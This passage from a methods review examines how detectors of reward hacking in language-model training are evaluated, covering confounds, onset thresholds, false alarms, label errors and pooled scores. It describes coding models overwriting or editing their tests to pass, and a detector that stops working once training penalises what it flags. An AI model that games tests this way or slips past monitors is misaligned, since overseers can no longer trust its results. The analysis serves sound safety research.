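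Even within reward hacking, detectors don't always transfer. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined eleven public datasets of honest and hacking responses. Its detectors are language models that read one response at a time, not training histories. A model fine-tuned on free-form responses had an AUROC of 0.997 on similar responses but 0.445 on multiple-choice ones. A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice responses had 0.999 on similar responses and 0.492 on free-form ones.

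*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against combining different kinds of hacking into one rate. It distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests, tampering with the environment that runs the code, and neglecting qualities that the reward doesn't measure.

Nobody appears to have tested the same detector on all three failures: memorised labels or shortcuts, mode collapse and reward hacking. Naik and colleagues predicted low accuracy and diverging loss instead, and Abahana's classes include only one of the three, reward hacking.

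### Signals that rise together

Many quantities rise steadily during training, and any two of them will correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose researchers save a checkpoint every 20 steps up to step 200, and the model starts hacking after step 100. The step number, used as a detector, ranks all five later checkpoints above all five earlier ones, for an AUROC of 1. Adding ten checkpoints from a healthy run, saved at the same steps, lowers this only to 0.83. If the researchers compare the two runs at the same step, the AUROC is 0.5, because the step number contains no information about which run is hacking. Any signal that grows steadily in both runs would produce the same three results.

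Beigi and colleagues report that checkpoints with higher PRIME scores also misbehave more on tasks unrelated to coding. The scores and the misbehaviour could both be rising simply because training went on longer. Their gold-reward experiment is more informative because it broke this shared trend, reducing hacking while the PRIME score stayed high.

Researchers can also correlate the changes between checkpoints instead of the values. This removes a steady trend, but if both signals change faster as training continues, their changes will still correlate.

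### Whole runs, healthy runs and simple baselines

Neighbouring checkpoints in a run are nearly identical. If researchers split checkpoints at random, they may train the detector on step 100 and test it on step 120 of the same run. Holding out whole runs for testing prevents this.

In Abahana's early-warning test, a simple statistical model used measurements from one checkpoint to predict which responses would turn into hacks by the next, and reached an AUROC of 0.821. However, Abahana split the comparisons at random, so the same prompts and runs appeared in both the training and test data. It cautions that the result may not transfer to new prompts or runs.

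Much of that score could come from recognising the training setting. The hacking rate was 14.5% in the most aggressive setting and zero in the reference settings, where responses changed little. A detector that scored every comparison by its setting's overall hacking rate would reach an AUROC of about 0.75 without using any information about the individual response.

Noise in the judge's scores may explain some of the rest. A high judge score beforehand was the strongest predictor of a hack, and a low training reward beforehand also predicted one. Even if nothing real has changed, an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low reward by a higher one. A fall in the judge's score combined with a rise in the training reward meets the definition of a hack.

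A fair test also needs healthy runs that use the same starting model, prompts and training settings as the failing ones, but with the loophole closed. The healthy model must still learn something, or any measure that changes during learning will separate the two groups. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to code both with and without the chance to overwrite its tests, using ten random seeds for each experiment. On an easier set of problems, six of the ten unmonitored runs with the loophole ended in hacking, so a single run could have suggested either that the loophole leads to hacking or that it doesn't.

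When there are few runs, a useless detector can look perfect by luck. With three failing and three healthy runs, it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking every failing run above every healthy one. With five of each, the chance is 1 in 252. If researchers try twenty independent, useless signals on the smaller set, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look perfect. They should therefore choose the signal and its threshold before they see the test runs, or choose them on one set of runs and report the results on another.

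Finally, a forecast should be more accurate than a prediction based on the model's current behaviour. For reward hacking, the simplest baseline uses the current hacking rate, the step number and the training settings. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking also state the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed.

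### When does a failure begin?

Studies use at least four thresholds for reward hacking. EleutherAI predicted whether an exploit would exceed 10% of responses. Beigi and colleagues require a rate of 25% at two consecutive evaluations, and Deng and colleagues require hacking in half of all rollouts. Wong and colleagues count a model as hacking when its exploits outnumber its correct answers.

The following invented run shows how much the choice matters.

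| Step | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks (%) | 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 27 | 22 | 31 | 38 | 46 | 55 |
| Correct answers (%) | 30 | 36 | 40 | 42 | 41 | 40 | 37 | 33 | 28 | 22 |

Now suppose a detector raises its alarm at step 120.

| Definition of onset | Onset | Alarm at step 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% of responses | 60 | 60 steps late |
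| At least 25% at two evaluations in a row | 140 | 20 steps early |
| More exploits than correct answers | 160 | 40 steps early |
| At least 50% of rollouts | 200 | 80 steps early |

The 25% rule dates the onset to step 140, but nobody could confirm it until step 160. If the rule didn't require two evaluations in a row, the brief rise at step 100 would have counted as the onset.

When onset is defined by comparing exploits with correct answers, it also depends on the difficulty of the task. If the model could solve only 10% of the problems throughout, the same hacking curve would put the onset at step 60 instead of 160. Wong and colleagues found that hacking began about 70 steps later on easier problems than on harder ones. Part of that delay may come from their definition, because a model that gives more correct answers needs more exploits to outnumber them. They also count a run as hacking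 if its share of correct answers falls below half of the starting model's, so a general loss of ability can be labelled as hacking.

A test can use several thresholds instead of relying on one, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did with their twelve pairs. They chose the most common onset, or the earlier step in a tie. The spread between the earliest and latest onsets also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. For the invented run, the onsets would range from step 60 to step 200, which is too wide a spread to support a claim that the alarm came early.

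### False alarms over a whole run

Engineers usually check a run many times, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check and 200 independent checkpoints in a healthy run,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

Suppose 5 of 100 runs fail and the detector catches all five. It will also raise an alarm in about 82 of the 95 healthy runs, so only 6% of the runs with an alarm will be failing.

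Real checkpoints are not independent. If the 200 checkpoints formed 20 independent blocks of ten, with the same result throughout each block, the chance of a false alarm would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If all 200 always gave the same result, the chance would be 1%.

Correlation also weakens the common remedy of waiting for two alarms in a row. With independent checkpoints, this would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 87% to about 2%. In the example with blocks, every false alarm lasts for ten checkpoints, so the chance would stay at 18%.

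Engineers seldom know how strongly their checkpoints correlate, so the most useful figure is the share of complete healthy runs with at least one alarm. If a detector raises no alarm in ten healthy runs, the true share could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the share is below 1% would take about 300 healthy runs without an alarm.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct also depends on how many of the tested runs fail. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Naik and colleagues' forecast caught 270 of 289 failures. Their reported accuracy implies 12 false alarms among 493 healthy runs, or 2.4%, so about 96% of the alarms were correct. But 37% of the runs failed, partly because the researchers deliberately chose many settings near the border between success and failure. If 1% of runs failed and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only 28% of the alarms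 would be correct.

### Errors in the answer key

Every AUROC also depends on the reference labels, which may be wrong. Let p be the share of reference positives that are really negative, and q the share of reference negatives that are really positive. If the errors are independent of the detector's score, then

measured AUROC = (1 − p − q) × true AUROC + (p + q)/2

Menon and colleagues (2015) derived this in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. To see why it holds, take one reference positive and one reference negative at random, with p = 0.20, q = 0.05 and a true AUROC of 0.90.

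| Labels of the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the reference positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| One wrong | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Both wrong | 0.01 | 0.10 |

When one label is wrong, both items really belong to the same class, so either is equally likely to score higher. When both are wrong, the detector's correct rankings count as mistakes. The weighted average is 0.684 + 0.115 + 0.001 = 0.80, so the label errors lower the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, and they would lower a perfect detector's AUROC to 0.875.

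Errors of this kind shrink the differences between detectors but don't change their order, as long as p + q is below 1. The differences shrink most when failures are rare. If 1% of responses are hacks, and a judge catches them all but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, about half of the reference positives are false. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then score about 0.70.

When the judge and the detector make the same mistakes, the measured AUROC can be too high instead. Suppose 100 of 200 responses are hacks, and 50 of the hacks and 20 of the honest responses edit the test file. A detector that flags only these 70 responses has a true AUROC of 0.65. If the judge labels the same 70 as hacks and the rest as honest, the measured AUROC is 1.

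In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a coding model and had GPT-5.4 label most of them. GPT-5.4 could see how the model had changed the tests, as well as the 15 features of the code's structure that a simple detector used. That detector had an AUROC of 0.988 on problems where the model could edit the tests and 0.500 on problems where it could not.

The higher figure may largely reflect real detection, because editing a test is often a real shortcut. A person checked 305 of the attempts with help from a language model and agreed with 97.0% of the labels. But the judge's labels alone can't show how much of the detector's success came from using the same evidence as the judge.

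The answer key must also define what counts as a hack. Jiang, Li and colleagues distinguish attempting a shortcut from successfully using it to pass the visible tests. Where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained to find successful exploits had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 when ranking attempts on the same problem. Most did worse than chance because their training labels marked failed attempts as negative.

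### Why pooled scores mislead

Researchers often pool their test cases and calculate a single AUROC. This score can be high even if the detector only recognises which dataset each case came from. Suppose one dataset contains 90 hacks and 10 honest responses, and another contains 10 hacks and 90 honest responses. A detector that scores every response in the first dataset 1 and every response in the second 0 has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, although it can't distinguish hacks from honest responses within either dataset.

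Quan and colleagues therefore report both the pooled AUROC and the average over six sources. They also separate two sources that contain long records of tool use.

| Detector | Pooled | Average of six sources | Two tool-use sources | Other four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.878 | 0.978 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.902 | 0.978 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
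| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.791 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.805 |

Qwen has the highest pooled score, but Gemini does better on average within each source. GPT-5 Nano has the lowest pooled score but beats both Llama models on the tool-use sources. These sources also differ from the others in length, types of hack and labelling, so the table doesn't show that tool use itself makes hacks harder to detect.

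An average over sources can hide failures too. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one source it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

HACKTRACE shows the same problem within a single dataset. Where the model could edit the tests, 333 attempts were successful exploits, and 80% of these came from three programming problems. A detector that recognised only those three problems could reach a pooled AUROC of 0.90. CodeBERT, a language model for code that the researchers trained to find successful exploits, had a pooled AUROC of 0.929, but this fell to 0.737 when they compared only attempts at the same problem and averaged the results. A detector that uses the coding model's activations scored 0.989 pooled and 0.987 within problems. The two detectors' pooled scores are similar, but only the second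 could reliably tell an exploit from other attempts at the same problem.

A fair test on training histories compares failing and healthy runs on the same task at the same step, then averages the results over tasks. A detector that passes this test may still fail later if engineers use it to steer training, because penalising a signal can make it unreliable. When Jiang, Li and colleagues penalised whatever a word-based detector flagged, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240.
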